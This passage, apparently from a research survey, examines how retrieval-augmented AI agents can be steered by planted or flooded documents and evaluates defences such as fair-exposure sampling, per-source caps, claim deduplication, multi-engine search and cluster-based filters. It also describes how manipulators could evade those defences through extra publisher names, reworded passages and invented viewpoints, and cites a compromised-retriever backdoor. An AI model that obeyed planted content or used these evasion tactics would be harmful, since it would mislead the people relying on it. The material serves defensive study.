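The sum runs over every place in the ranking. For an agent that reads everything on a short list, a common simplification is to set attention to 1 for the first k places and 0 for the rest. A passage's exposure is then the probability that it makes the list. If ten passages are equally relevant and the agent reads five, each should have an exposure of 0.5.

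A fixed ranking can't achieve this, since it gives five of the passages an exposure of 1 and the other five an exposure of 0 every time. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) therefore evaluates systems that draw a new ranking for each request. Under its principle of equal expected exposure, items of the same relevance should receive the same average exposure across these rankings.

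In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) instead keep running totals of the attention each item has received and the attention it deserved. Suppose two passages with relevance .6 and .4 compete for a single place. Over ten requests, the first should get the place six times and the second four times. The system reorders each new list to reduce the accumulated imbalance, as long as NDCG stays above a set minimum. Diaz and colleagues point out that these totals combine different questions, so a system could compensate an item for missed attention by ranking it higher on a question it suits poorly. To avoid this, they measure exposure separately for each question.

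Equal exposure preserves most of a ranking's quality only when the items are similarly relevant. In the job example, giving men and women equal average exposure lowered the ranking's discounted cumulative gain (the sum that NDCG normalises) from 3.819 to 3.803. But Singh and Joachims note that the rule would produce the same ranking even if the second group were almost irrelevant, wasting roughly every second place. They also describe a version that makes exposure proportional to relevance, which avoids much of that waste.

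### Drawing a ranking at random

The usual way to draw rankings is Plackett–Luce sampling. The system draws a passage for first place, removes it from the pool, draws another for second place, and so on. In the version that Kim and Diaz (2025), in *Towards Fair RAG*, use, the chance of drawing passage d next is

exp(s(d)^α) / Σ exp(s(d′)^α)

Here s is the retriever's score, rescaled to run from 1 to 2, and the sum covers every passage still in the pool. The operator sets the fairness parameter α. At α = 0, every passage has the same chance of being drawn, and as α grows, the draws come closer to the retriever's original order.

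The table shows how this affects a flooding author's advantage. It gives the chances of ranking first for the six passages from the MMR example, three slanted (relevance .93 to .95) and three ordinary (.78 to .85).

| α | Most relevant slanted passage | Most relevant ordinary passage | Any slanted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| 1 | 24% | 13% | 68% |
| 2 | 37% | 5% | 91% |
| 4 | 84% | 0% | 100% |

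The sampler uses the retriever's score to measure how much exposure each passage deserves, and an author who floods the corpus writes passages to raise that score. This advantage disappears only at α = 0, where irrelevant passages are as likely to be sampled as relevant ones.

### Random rankings and the quality of answers

Kim and Diaz tested how much randomness language models can tolerate. They combined three retrievers with four models from the Flan family to make 12 systems, and ran them on seven personalisation tasks. For each request they drew 100 rankings, gave the model the top five passages from each, and averaged the quality of the outputs. They repeated this with α at 1, 2, 4 and 8.

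They measured unfairness with a disparity score, the sum of the squared exposures divided by k. A fixed list of five passages scores 1. If ten passages each have an exposure of .5, the score is .5, and a uniform draw of five from 200 candidates scores .025. For the two tasks the paper reports in detail, the next table shows how many of the 12 systems did at least as well as they did with a fixed ranking. One task is classification using academic papers, and the other is writing using news articles.

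| Disparity | Classification | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| .8 to 1 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| .6 to .8 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| .4 to .6 | 5 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| .2 to .4 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 0 to .2 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Moderate randomness usually maintained or improved output quality. Most of the changes above a disparity of .2 were not statistically significant, and only one of the significant changes was a loss, of .02. Near-uniform sampling lowered quality in all 24 cases, significantly in 21 of them, and one of the best writing systems lost a third of its score, falling by .15 from .449.

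Kim and Diaz suggest that shuffling may remove distracting passages that happen to score well, or bring in useful ones that the retriever ranked too low. Random draws were also unusually safe with their data. In the writing task, about 31% of the available items improved the model's output when the model read each one alone, so a random draw of five would usually include one or two useful items. For an agent searching the web, a far smaller share of the items would be useful. The Flan models are also several generations old, and the experiments included no manipulator, so the results show that moderate randomness can do little harm to output quality, but not that it protects against manipulation.

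Giving sources equal places on the list did not guarantee that models used them equally. Kim and Diaz had another model check which of the five passages supported the finished text. Fairer retrieval generally led to more even use of sources, but the models also drew on fewer passages overall. When most of the passages were only marginally useful, the models relied on a few strong ones, which could make exposure less equal again.

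### Enforced exposure and the generated text

Two papers from 2026 controlled the makeup of the list and measured whether the output reflected it. *Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) used 4,800 Wikipedia biographies, half of them about women. GPT-4o-mini received five biographies at a time and was asked to name, for example, good role models in a field. Tikoo compared four ways of choosing the five from 50 candidates, with 80 runs for each.

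| Ranking method | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of citations | Entries citing the supplied text correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Plackett–Luce sampling | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced exposure | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Representative sampling | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Random sampling did not correct the skew, because it drew from scores that already favoured men. Forced exposure reserves about half of the places for women, but their share of exposure was still only 29%, because the measure gives more weight to the top places and women tended to get the lower ones. Representative sampling tracks this weighted exposure as the list fills up and adjusts the odds of each draw to bring women's share to half.

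With every method, women's share of citations followed their share of the retrieved list but was 1 to 11 points higher. Forced exposure more than doubled women's share of citations without reducing correct citations. Representative sampling reached parity in exposure but lost more than a quarter of the correct citations, which Tikoo attributes to less relevant biographies entering the list. An agent that reads all five passages may gain little from exact parity in position-weighted exposure, so reserving places looks like the better choice here.

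Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a similar link in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to choose between a liberal and a conservative answer, or between a man and a woman who both fitted a description. Zhao and colleagues varied the slant of the documents at each position and fitted the equation

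output bias = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + b

E₁ is the average slant of the first-place documents across all the questions, w₁ is the weight the model gives to that place, and b is mostly the model's own lean. All biases run from −1 (liberal or male) to 1 (conservative or female). For political questions, the equation explained 90% to 99% of the variation when tested on mixes of documents that the researchers had not used to fit it. It worked less well for some of the gender questions, and explained only 40% of the variation for Gemma with five documents, possibly because Gemma often refused to answer. The researchers prompted the models to answer from the documents, which probably strengthened the link between the documents' slant and the answers' slant.

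The weights also differed between models. On political questions, Llama and Gemma relied most on the first documents, whereas Qwen weighted them more evenly. The assumption that an agent gives equal weight to everything on its list is therefore only an approximation.

Zhao and colleagues then used the equation to choose documents. Their method, FARO, looks for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted average bias between −.1 and .1. The table shows the measured bias with five documents.

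| Model | Political: before → after | Gender: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −.25 → .04 | −.66 → −.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −.14 → −.13 | −.42 → −.25 |
| Mistral 7B | −.37 → .08 | −.50 → −.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −.42 → −.04 | −.48 → −.09 |

Relevance stayed between .88 and 1, on a scale where selecting the five most relevant of 20 candidates scores 1 and selecting the five least relevant scores 0. In the political case, though, part of the bias came from the models themselves. Qwen scored −.80 without any documents. To bring its answers close to balance, FARO has to give it documents that lean conservative on average. An operator who wants balanced evidence should therefore not use a method that aims for balanced conclusions.

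Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, give another reason not to rely on exposure alone. They had two small models write short encyclopedia articles and titles using ten retrieved documents, and compared accuracy across groups of subjects, such as popular and obscure ones. Retrieval widened the accuracy gaps between groups. A group's accuracy correlated, sometimes strongly, with how many documents reached the model, but also with how useful the group's documents were and how much the model drew on them.

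### Random draws against a flooding author

None of these experiments included a manipulator, but a calculation shows what equal exposure could do against one. Suppose ten passages are equally relevant, some of them are slanted towards the office, and the agent reads five drawn uniformly at random. Slanted passages form a majority in 186 of the 252 possible lists (74%) if six of the ten are slanted, and in 66 (26%) if four are.

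An operator could also run the agent several times, with a new draw each time, and take the most common recommendation. The last column of the table assumes nine runs and an agent that always follows the majority of its five passages.

| Slanted passages out of ten | Slanted majority in one draw | Slanted side wins a vote of nine draws |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 26% | 6% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
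| 6 | 74% | 94% |
| 7 | 92% | over 99.9% |

Voting amplifies whichever side has more passages, so it protects the agent while slanted passages are a minority but makes the wrong result almost certain once they are the majority. In Wu and Saxena's heaviest attack, each question had ten injected articles and about ten ordinary ones, so a few more injected articles would have given the slanted side a majority.

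Random draws help against a single well-aimed article. MMR almost always kept such an article, while a uniform draw of five from ten would leave it out half the time. A fixed ranking is also worse than a draw when slanted passages score slightly higher than the rest, because if four of them rank at the top, every list of five it produces has a slanted majority.

The manipulator needs fewer articles than the table suggests, because Plackett–Luce sampling favours high scores. With the average odds from the six-passage example at α = 1, four slanted articles out of ten would take first place 59% of the time, about as often as six would in a uniform draw (60%). Real agents also don't simply follow the majority of their passages, so an operator would have to measure the benefit of voting for each decision.

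Voting also requires the draws to be independent. Singh and Joachims recommend giving the same user the same ranking whenever a query is repeated, because changing results confuse people. An agent that sent such a service the same query nine times would get the same list nine times. The operator should therefore fetch a large candidate pool once and make the random draws itself. This also avoids relying on a hostile selector to randomise properly.

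### Fairness per article and fairness per source

The calculation gives each article its own share of exposure, so publishers can gain exposure by publishing more. Suppose four publishers each have one relevant article, and a property firm keeps adding articles that are just as relevant. The table shows how many of the agent's five places the firm can expect to get.

| Firm's articles | Equal exposure per article | Equal exposure per source |
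|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 36 | 4.5 | 1 |

With fairness per source, the firm's articles compete with one another for the firm's single place. This limits the exposure an author can gain by publishing many articles under one name, but doesn't stop an author who uses many names. It also doesn't require judging which side an article takes, so it avoids the errors that a hostile tone or an ambiguous argument can cause in that judgement.

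Grouping articles by source is not enough to produce this cap. Singh and Joachims tested their method on 25 news articles, 15 from one feed and 10 from another. Their simplest rule equalises the average exposure per article in each group, so the larger feed still gets 60% of the total exposure. Diaz and colleagues describe two ways to set a group's total exposure. A system can make it proportional to how much relevant material the group produces, which does not cap an author who floods the system, or it can give every group the same total, which does.

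Dividing exposure by source can still reward a source for publishing more documents. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition for search researchers in which each team submitted 100 rankings for each query, and the organisers added up each author's exposure across them. They calculated each author's fair share from an ideal ranking of the relevant papers, so an author with more relevant papers was entitled to more exposure. This is reasonable for scientists who publish real research, but it would give a property firm a larger share for every convincing article it added.

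A cap per source has drawbacks. It gives a research institute with 40 sound studies no more space than a blogger with one relevant post. It also doesn't correct a skewed supply, such as 20 landlords publishing one article each, because each landlord is a separate source.

For shopping agents, the choice between equal exposure per product and equal exposure per brand depends on what the operator considers a fair share. Equal exposure per product would reduce the leading brand's exposure in Hou and colleagues' search results to its share of the catalogue, if its products are no more relevant than the others. Equal exposure per brand would reduce it further and give a brand with one product as much space as a brand with 50.

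### Average fairness and the single decision

Exposure can be fair on average even if every individual list is one-sided. Suppose five relevant passages favour office work and five favour remote work. A system could toss a coin for each request and return all five office passages on heads and all five remote-work passages on tails. Each passage would appear in half of the lists, as equal expected exposure requires, but no agent would read both sides.

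Uniform draws are much better than this, but they still produce lopsided lists by chance. From the same ten passages, 52 of the 252 possible lists (21%) contain at least four passages from one side. A viewpoint quota would exclude all of them. Kim and Diaz averaged over 100 rankings per request to measure fairness, but note that a working system draws only one. FARO has a similar limitation because it constrains the average bias over a set of questions. It could meet its target with conservative documents for half of the questions and liberal ones for the other half.

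*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) illustrates the problem using the example of two equally good candidates for one job. A coin toss gives both the same chance, so it is fair beforehand, but afterwards only one has the job. Over many such decisions, each candidate wins about half the time. Similarly, if 1,000 companies consult agents about office policy, random draws prevent one fixed list from pushing them all in the same direction. But a company that closes its second office after an unlucky draw gains nothing from the balanced lists that other companies received.

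The remedy is to set limits on every list as well as on the average. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) gives algorithms that draw at random from the rankings in which each group has between a minimum and a maximum number of the top k places. The basic algorithm's running time grows with the square of k and in proportion to the number of groups, so short lists take little compute. An operator could treat viewpoints as the groups and require two or three passages from each side in every list of five, but this again requires stance labels. Limiting each publisher to one article requires only a reliable record of who published what.

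## Searching more widely and counting repeated claims once

MMR, viewpoint quotas and exposure rules can only choose from the pool fetched by an earlier search. Two other remedies work outside the ranking step. One searches again for what the pool lacks, and the other stops claims from gaining weight through repetition.

### The limit set by the candidate pool

Wang (2026), in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, proves the limit for recommenders. Suppose we hide the last item each person chose and test whether the system recommends it. A person's NDCG is at most 1 if that item is among the candidates the reranker reads, and 0 otherwise. The average NDCG therefore cannot exceed the share of people whose item reached the reranker.

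In eight collections of shopping, film and news data, the first 100 candidates contained only 2% to 19% of the hidden items. These shares are low partly because there is no query and only one item counts as right, even if others would have suited the person. Nine language models then reranked candidates from the three main shopping collections, and none significantly improved on a simple recommender's order.

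Fetching more candidates is the simplest way to loosen the limit. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), which trains a retriever for indirect queries, reports that 34% of the relevant Twitter posts were in the top 100 and 63% in the top 1,000. The limit also applies to an agent's memory. According to *LUCid* (2026), no later step can recover a past session that the first search missed.

But a deeper pool still comes from the same ranking, and Hou and colleagues note that a few brands can dominate even a large pool. Their benchmark, ARSBench, contains 2,085 products and 131,459 reviews from JD and Taobao. Even an ideal reranker ran out of features to add on this data.

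### Searching for what the results lack

Hou and colleagues' defence, Antidote, has two parts. The first, Forage, starts with ten products for the original query and then goes through four steps, four times over:

1. It scores every product feature in the current pool by how much exposure the feature already gets.
2. It passes the ten lowest-scoring features to a language model, which picks one that makes sense as a search term.
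3. It adds this term to the original query and fetches up to ten more products.
4. It merges them into the pool and removes duplicates, for a maximum of 50 products.

Forage calculates a feature's exposure score by adding up the typicalities of the products that have it, rather than just counting those products. To measure typicality, Forage builds a table of which products have which features and finds the table's dominant pattern (its leading singular vector). A product's typicality is the cosine between its own features and that pattern, and ranges from 0 to 1.

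Suppose a search for earbuds returns four products. The first three all have noise cancelling and a charging case, and the third is also waterproof. The fourth lists only bone conduction.

| Feature | Products with it | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise cancelling | 3 | 2.87 |
| Charging case | 3 | 2.87 |
| Waterproof | 1 | .94 |
| Bone conduction | 1 | 0 |

Waterproofing and bone conduction each appear once, but waterproofing belongs to an otherwise typical product. A search for "earbuds bone conduction" is more likely to find a different kind of earbud, so Forage ranks that term first. Forage uses the language model to reject advertising phrases and model numbers, which are also rare. The model cannot propose a feature that is not among the ten.

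Hou and colleagues compared Forage with other ways of choosing the next search term, using JD data and a Qwen 3.5 model. Every method made the same number of searches.

| How the next term was chosen | Share of the category's features covered | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 16% | .720 |
| MMR | 17% | .723 |
| A language model planned all terms in advance | 17% | .724 |
| The rarest feature | 19% | .729 |
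| A language model chose among the rarest features | 21% | .735 |
| Forage | 24% | .743 |

A single ordinary search scored .721, so extra searches barely helped unless the terms were well chosen. Letting a language model choose among the rarest features, with no typicality score, gave about two-thirds of Forage's gain and is easier to build. MMR chose search terms here, so its result does not show how well it would pick products from a pool. Even Forage missed more than three-quarters of the features that the platform lists for a category.

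On Taobao, with GPT-5.5 as the recommender, Forage ran five searches instead of one, used about 134,000 tokens instead of 87,000, and took 32 seconds instead of 20. NDCG@10 rose from .724 to .740, and the share of suitable products in the top ten rose from 56.0% to 57.5%, or about one more suitable product in every seven lists. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged suitability for 100 invented shoppers with different tastes in matters such as price, brands and warranties, so real shoppers might value the added products differently. On scientific claims, *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) warns that continuing to search can bring in noise, although stopping early can leave one-sided evidence.

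Forage addresses skewed supply, but Hou and colleagues did not test it against a manipulator. They point out that it widens exposure without checking whether sources are trustworthy, so the extra searches may bring in unreliable material. Forage also depends on the platform, because it can search only for features that the platform has already returned, and the platform decides what each new search returns.

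Using the same idea for documents would take more work, because articles don't come with a list of features. An agent advising on office policy would first need a language model to list the arguments in its pool of articles. It could then search for a rare one, with a query such as "return to office childcare". This might uncover the other side of the question, but it might equally find an unusual argument for the same side.

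### Recording each claim once

Antidote's second part, Sieve, deals with the reviews a shopping agent reads when ranking products. In the reviews Hou and colleagues sampled, only about 20% of the text described a concrete aspect of the product or service, such as noise or delivery. Much of the rest was general praise, which a manipulator can easily imitate.

Sieve first has a language model extract claims from each review. A claim consists of an aspect, an observation about it, and whether the observation is positive or negative, so the model would extract "the motor is quiet" but not "best purchase ever." The model then gives claims with the same meaning a common label. For each label, it records only whether there is at least one positive claim and whether there is at least one negative claim, so forty reviews praising the quiet motor produce the same entry as one. The ranking model reads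 these entries instead of the reviews.

To test this, Hou and colleagues took the product that a model had ranked last and added invented but plausible claims to some or all of its reviews. The table shows how many places the product rose.

| Share of reviews altered | 20% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no defence | 13 | 28 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 with Sieve | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen 3.5, no defence | 18 | 33 | 44 |
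| Qwen 3.5 with Sieve | 12 | 14 | 16 |

The lists held about 50 products, so a rise of 40 places moves the last product to roughly tenth, while a rise of 14 moves it to around 36th. Sieve made little difference to GPT-5.5's ranking when only 20% of the reviews were altered. It removes most of the benefit of repeating a false claim, but it does not check whether claims are true, so a false claim that appears only once still gets an entry.

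Empty praise had much less effect. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence of it to every review, the product rose by only 2 places with the full defence. Without the step that merges equivalent claims, it rose by 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 17 with Qwen 3.5. The extraction step should have removed all of this praise, since none of it concerned a concrete aspect. Most likely, the extractor let some of it through as claims, and merging kept these mistakes from adding up.

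All of Antidote's measured resistance to manipulation therefore comes from Sieve. Forage improved coverage and recommendation quality, but these results provide no evidence that searching more widely protects an agent from an attack.

Recording each claim once also discards information from honest reviews. If 200 buyers report a broken hinge and one buyer praises it, Sieve records one positive and one negative entry, as it would if the numbers were reversed. This did no visible harm in the tests without an attack, where adding Sieve alone changed NDCG@10 from .724 to .726, but that average could still hide bad choices on products with a common fault.

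### Keeping one report from each group of copies

Metales and colleagues tested a milder rule for news that removes copies but still counts independent reports of the same claim separately. Copying is common enough to matter, since 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English-language articles closely matched an article from another outlet.

Metales and colleagues simulated a news stream in which each false claim arrived as one report and ten copies. Language models judged the claims after seeing either every report or only the earliest report from each group of detected copies.

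| Model | False claims accepted: all reports → one per group | True claims accepted: all reports → one per group |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 56% → 35% | 28% → 24% |
| phi4 | 57% → 33% | 51% → 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% → 65% | 85% → 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% → 47% | 69% → 67% |

Removing copies helped all four models and lost few true claims, but at least a third of the false claims still got through. The rule works only as well as the copy detector. A standard detector, which looks for shared runs of words, linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the articles that a language model had reworded.

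Even a detector that catches 92% of copies is not accurate enough for a system that simply counts sources. With ten copies, the detector has a 57% chance (1 − .92¹⁰) of missing at least one, and the system counts each missed copy as a new source. As expected, a rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate sources let in 57% of the copied falsehoods.

To catch rewording, Metales and colleagues compared names, dates and figures instead of phrases. Their second detector treats a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details are new. It caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had reworded and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it recognised 17% of the pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. With both detectors running on 15,084 real articles, acceptance of reworded falsehoods fell from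 around 60% to 14% for phi4 and 9% for Llama. Acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama.

Neither detector helps against a manipulator who publishes several different pages. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted fabricated recommendations in the search results of 13 models. The models endorsed the target more often as the number of distinct sources grew, but repeating one source had no such effect. When three seemingly unrelated pages, which would have passed any test for copies, recommended the same product or service, the models passed the recommendation on in 25% of cases on average. The rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 73% for Gemini 3 Flash.

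### When counting once loses evidence

Reports from the same source can contain separate evidence. For example, a research institute might run three surveys on remote work, each with its own errors. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated what a reader loses by counting such a source only once.

In their puzzles, a hidden fact is either 0 or 1. Two sources each issue three reports about it, and each report is right 65% of the time. A dependence parameter sets how closely the errors in one source's reports are linked, from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies). The error in the table is the average squared distance from the exact probability.

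| Dependence | 0 | .3 | .6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | 3 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Error from using only each source's first report | .0447 | .0235 | .0117 | 0 |
| Error from counting every report as independent | 0 | .0092 | .0209 | .0296 |

Counting each source once is exactly right when its reports are copies. It is also better than counting every report when the dependence between them is .6, but worse when the dependence is .3 or less. If a fact is equally likely to be 0 or 1, three independent reports of 1 from one source should raise the probability that it is 1 to 86%, but counting them once raises it to only 65%. Using the majority of each source's reports instead of the first still gives each source one vote, but reduces the error at zero dependence to .0188.

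Shao and colleagues then gave the puzzles to language models and told them exactly how the reports depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly without help. They also followed an instruction to count each source once, which raised their error by .044 when the reports were independent. The same instruction raised the error of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 by .030 for independent reports and lowered it by .030 for copies.

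An agent on the open web is never told exactly how reports depend on one another, so these models would do less well there. The results still suggest giving a strong model information about where reports came from, instead of a fixed rule for counting them. However, when Metales and colleagues' note identified the reports as copies, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims about invented people, true or false. It seems to have treated the note as a reason to distrust the reports, when the note only meant that three reports should count as one.

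### Search routes that the manipulator does not control

A hostile selector can mislead an agent by leaving out the other side, without repeating any claims. Searching again through the same selector offers little protection. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) showed that a compromised retriever could keep misleading an agent that searched repeatedly, even though nobody had altered the documents.

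The agent needs a second way to find the material. *Agent-centric Information Access* (2025) describes an old way to do this, the meta-search engine, which sends a query to several independent search engines and merges their rankings. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) proposes that an agent do the same, but leaves open which rankers to choose and how to combine their results.

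The results depend on how the lists are combined. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each passage by adding up 1/rank across the lists. Suppose that, in order, a hostile engine returns office passages A, B, C, D and E, and an honest engine returns P, A, Q, B and R, where P, Q and R are remote passages.

| Passage | Hostile engine | Honest engine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 1 | .50 | 1.50 |
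| Remote P | – | 1 | 1.00 |
| Office B | .50 | .25 | .75 |
| Office C | .33 | – | .33 |
| Remote Q | – | .33 | .33 |

The merged top five has three office passages and two remote ones. That is far better than the hostile engine's list, but the honest engine alone gave remote work three places. Fusion ranks passages higher when they appear on both lists, so the hostile engine can push up selected passages that the honest engine also returned. It would be safer to use both engines only to fill the pool, then use a viewpoint quota to guarantee each side a place. A single honest engine is then enough to bring in the remote passages, if the operator's stance labels are right.

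Published tests of combined routes measure coverage. Wang merged the results of three retrieval methods for each of three Amazon product categories. The merged pool contained 10.1%, 4.5% and 2.9% of the hidden items, compared with 8.2%, 3.0% and 2.6% for the basic method. In every category, the best single method did slightly better than the merged pool. None of the three methods was hostile, so the case for independent routes as a defence rests on reasoning rather than a measured reduction in steering.

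Running several searches also doesn't always mean using several routes. *CARA* (2026) runs search agents in parallel and merges their findings, but all the agents explore the same knowledge graph. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents sharing a model family, a document collection or a tool may supply much less independent information than three messages suggest. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), a group of agents read one shared feed. The group accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether it decided by majority vote or a judge with access to the original posts reviewed the agents' reports. For the office question, searching the web, a library database and the company's own exit interviews would be better than running three agents on one search engine, because a property firm could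 flood the web results but would struggle to influence the other two sources.

An operator can use the overlap between two search routes to estimate how many relevant passages both have missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) derives a lower bound on that number for separate searchers. If each route finds 10 relevant passages that the other misses, and both find another 5, they have both missed at least 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. The 25 passages found are then at most 56% of the total. If the routes share 20 passages instead of 5 and the other counts stay the same, the minimum missed falls to 5.

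The bound assumes that passages one route finds easily are no harder for the other to find. A hostile selector breaks this assumption when it hides exactly the passages an honest one returns, so a small overlap can indicate manipulation as well as poor coverage. A large overlap is less informative because every route may have missed the same passages.

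## When the manipulator adapts to the diversity rule

Independent search routes can bring the other side's passages into the pool, and a diversity rule can then reserve places for them in the ranked list. But a manipulator who knows the rule can publish passages designed to get around it. Every diversity rule groups passages by a feature such as wording, viewpoint or publisher, and limits each group's share of the list. The rule therefore protects the agent only to the extent that it is hard to make a passage look like it belongs to a different group.

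### The price of another name

Suppose an agent reads ten passages and the operator allows at most two from any one source. A manipulator who appears to be g separate sources can take up to

min(10, 2g)

places. One name gets at most two places, three names can get a majority, and five can fill the list if their articles are relevant enough. The extra names can also make the articles more persuasive, as Chen and colleagues found with search agents.

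Lowering the cap to one place per source doubles the number of names a manipulator needs to fill the list, from five to ten. But filling the list honestly then also takes ten relevant sources, which a narrow question may not have.

The cap therefore requires a manipulator to create a few credible sources instead of one. If a convincing website costs $200, five cost $1,000, which is little to a property firm hoping to let a whole building. But the cap is a serious obstacle if each source needs three years of regular publishing to become credible.

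Sharing exposure equally among sources has the same weakness. In the earlier example with four honest publishers and five places, the firm could expect only one place if it published under a single name. With g names, it can expect 5g/(g + 4) places. Six names give it three places and 16 names give it four, which is as many as it would expect if the rule treated every article separately.

### Reworded passages and invented viewpoints

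A similarity penalty is easier to evade, because the manipulator needs no new names. In the earlier six-passage example, MMR cut the slanted side from three places to one because the slanted passages had a similarity of .9 to one another. The next table repeats the calculation with that similarity lowered to .5, the same as between all the other passages. Relevance and λ (.5) are unchanged.

| Passage | Relevance | Score for place 1 | Score for place 2 | Score for place 3 |
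|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted A | .95 | .475 (picked) | | |
| Slanted B | .94 | .470 | .220 (picked) | |
| Slanted C | .93 | .465 | .215 | .215 (picked) |
| Ordinary A | .85 | .425 | .175 | .175 |
| Ordinary B | .80 | .400 | .150 | .150 |
| Ordinary C | .78 | .390 | .140 | .140 |

The slanted passages regain all three places because every remaining candidate now loses the same .25, so the penalty no longer affects the order. A determinantal point process gives the same result, scoring the all-slanted set at .345 and the previous winner at .209. With λ at .5, the slanted passages fill the list once their similarity to one another drops below about .58, so they can be less varied than the ordinary ones.

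A viewpoint quota resists rewording, but its protection depends on who decides what counts as a viewpoint. Suppose a system groups the retrieved articles by the policy they recommend and guarantees each policy one of five places. The genuine articles recommend office work, hybrid work or remote work. The property firm then publishes articles for two more policies, "four fixed days in the office" and "office-based with remote Fridays". Both get a place, so three of the five passages now argue for working mostly in the office.

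An operator can prevent this by fixing the list of viewpoints before the search, but then a genuine proposal that nobody anticipated gets no guaranteed place either. A fixed list also depends on correct labels, and a manipulator would benefit from mistakes like the one Yang and colleagues' classifier made about voting machines.

### Isolated documents and tight clusters

Other defences look for traces that planted documents leave in the candidate pool, but they use different criteria. One treats a document as suspicious if it resembles the query but not the other documents, while others flag documents that resemble one another too closely.

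Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, look for isolated documents. They connect every pair of candidates with a link of strength

max(sim(a, b) − α × [sim(a, q) + sim(b, q)], 0)

where q is the query and α is .4. Each document repeatedly passes part of its score along its links, as in Google's PageRank, and the five documents with the highest scores reach the model. Suppose similarities run from 0 to 1. Two ordinary documents with a similarity of .82 to each other and .6 to the query have a link of .82 − .4 × 1.2 = .34. A planted document with a similarity of .95 to the query but .35 to an ordinary document has no link to it, because .35 − .4 × 1.55 is negative.

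This is almost the reverse of MMR because it favours documents that resemble the rest of the pool. Zheng and colleagues planted one document supporting a wrong answer among ten candidates and tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on three sets of factual questions.

| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence → GRADA | 59% → 10% | 56% → 3% | 47% → 9% |
| Accuracy without an attack, no defence → GRADA | 64% → 50% | 59% → 62% | 76% → 75% |

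The loss on HotpotQA probably occurs because its questions need facts from several documents, which may have little in common. GRADA also assumes that planted documents are a minority. Zheng and colleagues planted only one because five would have filled the undefended list. They argued that a clustering step could merge repetitive copies beforehand. Without that step, several similar planted documents would raise one another's scores.

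*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite observation, that documents planted for the same question tend to have similar embeddings. It splits the retrieved documents into two clusters by embedding and discards a suspiciously tight one, using word overlap to avoid discarding ordinary documents. The model then writes down what it already knows, compares this with the remaining documents, and decides which to trust. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B.

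| Planted documents out of five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Cluster filter alone | 50% | 2% | 3% | 19% | 6% |
| Cluster filter and model's own knowledge | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

A single planted document forms no cluster, so the filter alone missed it about half the time. The second stage caught most of the documents the filter missed, but Llama could already answer 70% of these questions without any documents, and it has no such knowledge of a company's exit interviews.

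Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BiRD*, detect the same closeness through rankings. They use each of the 20 retrieved documents as a query in its own right and check whether the resulting ranking matches the original one. A document's suspicion score is

relevance / (1 − rank correlation)

and the system discards documents that score above 2.5. A document with a relevance of .9 and a correlation of .8 scores 4.5 and is out. With a correlation of .1 it scores 1 and stays. Like BiasDef, which looks for relevance combined with slant, BiRD needs two signs together before it discards anything.

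These defences can treat the same documents in opposite ways. If a disability organisation publishes five similar articles on remote work, GRADA may promote them as well connected while the other two discard them as a cluster. More varied attacks also weaken defences based on clustering. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, such attacks raised the success rate from 1% or 2% to between 5% and 9% when at least two of the five documents were planted. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to assume that malicious documents form a separate cluster.

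Gao and colleagues observed the ranking pattern on contested topics, but they and the other two teams tested the defence only on factual questions. It protected against planted wrong answers in those tests, but whether it helps against true but one-sided articles is unknown.

### Limiting what a few passages can do

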